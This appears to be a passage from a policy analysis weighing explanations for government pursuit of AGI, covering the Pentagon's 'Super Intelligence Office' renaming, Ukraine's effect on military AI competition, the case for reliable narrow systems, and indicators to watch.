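On the domestic-interest account, offices and contractors will call existing work AGI if the label attracts money. DARPA did something similar when it carried the successful parts of Strategic Computing into "high performance computing". Budget lines with "AGI" or "superintelligence" in their titles may therefore fund no new work.

In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission did not change, and existing programmes, requests for proposals and partnerships continued. The office's main work includes the Maven targeting software.

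An executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers a program that sorts forms as well as a system that outperforms every human scientist. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the label more aspirational than accurate.

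The renaming only weakly supports the domestic-interest account. The president ordered it, and other departments, including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, also retitled their AI officials, so it was not a Pentagon office's attempt to win a bigger budget. In August 2025 the Pentagon had placed the office under its research chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That earlier change may have mattered more because it altered who supervised the office's work.

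Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI keeps attracting investment because promises about it are too vague and distant to check. This could apply to a military programme that promised AGI in fifteen years, but much less to the assistants and planning tools the Pentagon is buying, because staff can find out within a day whether the tools work.

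### Smaller wars and the arms race

A war between lesser powers could also affect what great powers build. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that such wars speed up competition in military AI, which may make war between great powers more likely. They consider the evidence for faster development strong but the link to great-power war contested. The table breaks their argument into smaller steps and adds a final step about general AI.

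| Step | Main evidence | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller wars speed up military AI | Development cycles in Ukraine shrank from years to months | Strong |
| The technology spreads, and other states spend more on it | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons and parts; other militaries moved money into drones | Fairly strong, though some of the spending might have come anyway |
| The competition makes great-power war more likely | Arms races between existing rivals have often preceded war | Contested |
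| The competition speeds up general AI | Private firms might reuse some methods | Weak |

Kempkey and colleagues' main example is Ukraine. Some Russian attack drones carry Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. A Ukrainian system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

They give several reasons to doubt that such competition leads to a great-power war. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks very expensive, which may favour the defender and so discourage war. They also cite the political scientist Paul Scharre, who doubts that "arms race" is the right term because spending on military AI has grown far more slowly than spending in past arms races.

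Even if every step in the argument up to great-power war is correct, militaries might still not pursue AGI. A drone that recognises tanks, for example, performs a narrow function, and its computer has to be small, cheap and light. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that fighting speeds up the development of narrow military AI. The war could also contribute to AGI indirectly, by making leaders more afraid of falling behind in all kinds of AI.

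### The case for reliable narrow systems

An armed force might prefer narrow systems even if AGI were available. A missile's guidance computer has one job, and engineers can test it in most of the conditions it will meet. A general model can receive almost any request, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of what it might do. Kempkey and colleagues note that militaries' preference for reliable and predictable systems could keep them from deploying risky AI, even under the pressure of war.

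Even rare errors are especially damaging in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a plan right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the plan, a plan with 100 steps will succeed only 37% of the time, and officers would not trust a campaign to a model with that success rate.

This argument is strong for weapons but much weaker for staff work, where people can check the output before anyone acts on it. If checking catches nine out of ten errors, the same plan will succeed about 90% of the time. Armies already depend on people, who do general work and make mistakes, and they manage those mistakes through training, supervision and second opinions. A general system could also write or operate narrow programs, so an army could use both kinds.

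The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and directs agencies to prioritise research on those qualities. The Pentagon has limited capacity to check for them. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Congress has also ordered assessments of major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to complete them. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, so a very powerful model used only by a small unit could be exempt.

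The need for reliability will probably slow the use of general AI in weapons more than in offices and headquarters. But it gives militaries little reason to avoid general AI altogether, particularly if their leaders think delay is more dangerous than unreliability.

### Signs to watch

The government now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so official names will be little help in distinguishing the accounts. What the government owns and what it pays extra for will be more informative.

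| Observation | Account it would support | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state trains its own general model, at great expense, when firms offer one as good | Threat | No company will accept the government's terms |
| The state restricts whom a laboratory may sell to, or takes control of its strongest model | Threat | Fear of the model itself, or of terrorists getting it |
| The Pentagon keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model and cuts staff posts as it does so | Cost of security | Congress has cut the budget for other reasons |
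| The state offers loans or purchase commitments and lets firms sell the results freely | National economy | Officials think a strong industry is the best defence |
| Projects keep their contractors and budgets while their stated purpose changes | Domestic interest | The new purpose is real and the old team suits it |

A state-owned training run would be the clearest sign that a military programme is pursuing general AI, but its purpose would matter. Retraining a commercial model on secret intelligence reports would count as adapting that model, and the cost-of-security account could explain it. Training a new general model from scratch, mostly on data that private firms also have, would make sense mainly if the government wanted exclusive control.

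The government could gain control over laboratories well before it owned them. The memorandum already offers help with vetting staff and protecting data centres to companies that want it. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Forcing laboratories to treat their models like nuclear secrets, an approach Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to consider, would be a sharp change. So would ordering a company to give the government a model it had decided not to release. The 30-day rule does not cover such a model, because the deadline runs from public release.

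The steering committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, may provide earlier evidence, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the report estimates the cost of a government project and describes China as close to AGI, that would support the threat-of-war explanation, especially if the next budget includes money for the project. If it deals mainly with licences, training and staff savings, that would suggest the Pentagon is more likely to buy AI than build it.

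Governments' responses would be particularly informative if intelligence agencies concluded that China was further behind than they had thought, while commercial models kept getting cheaper. A government that feared China would then have less reason to build its own AGI, and one that wanted cheap defence would have almost none. If a state project kept growing anyway, the first explanation to check would be the influence of the people and companies it employed.
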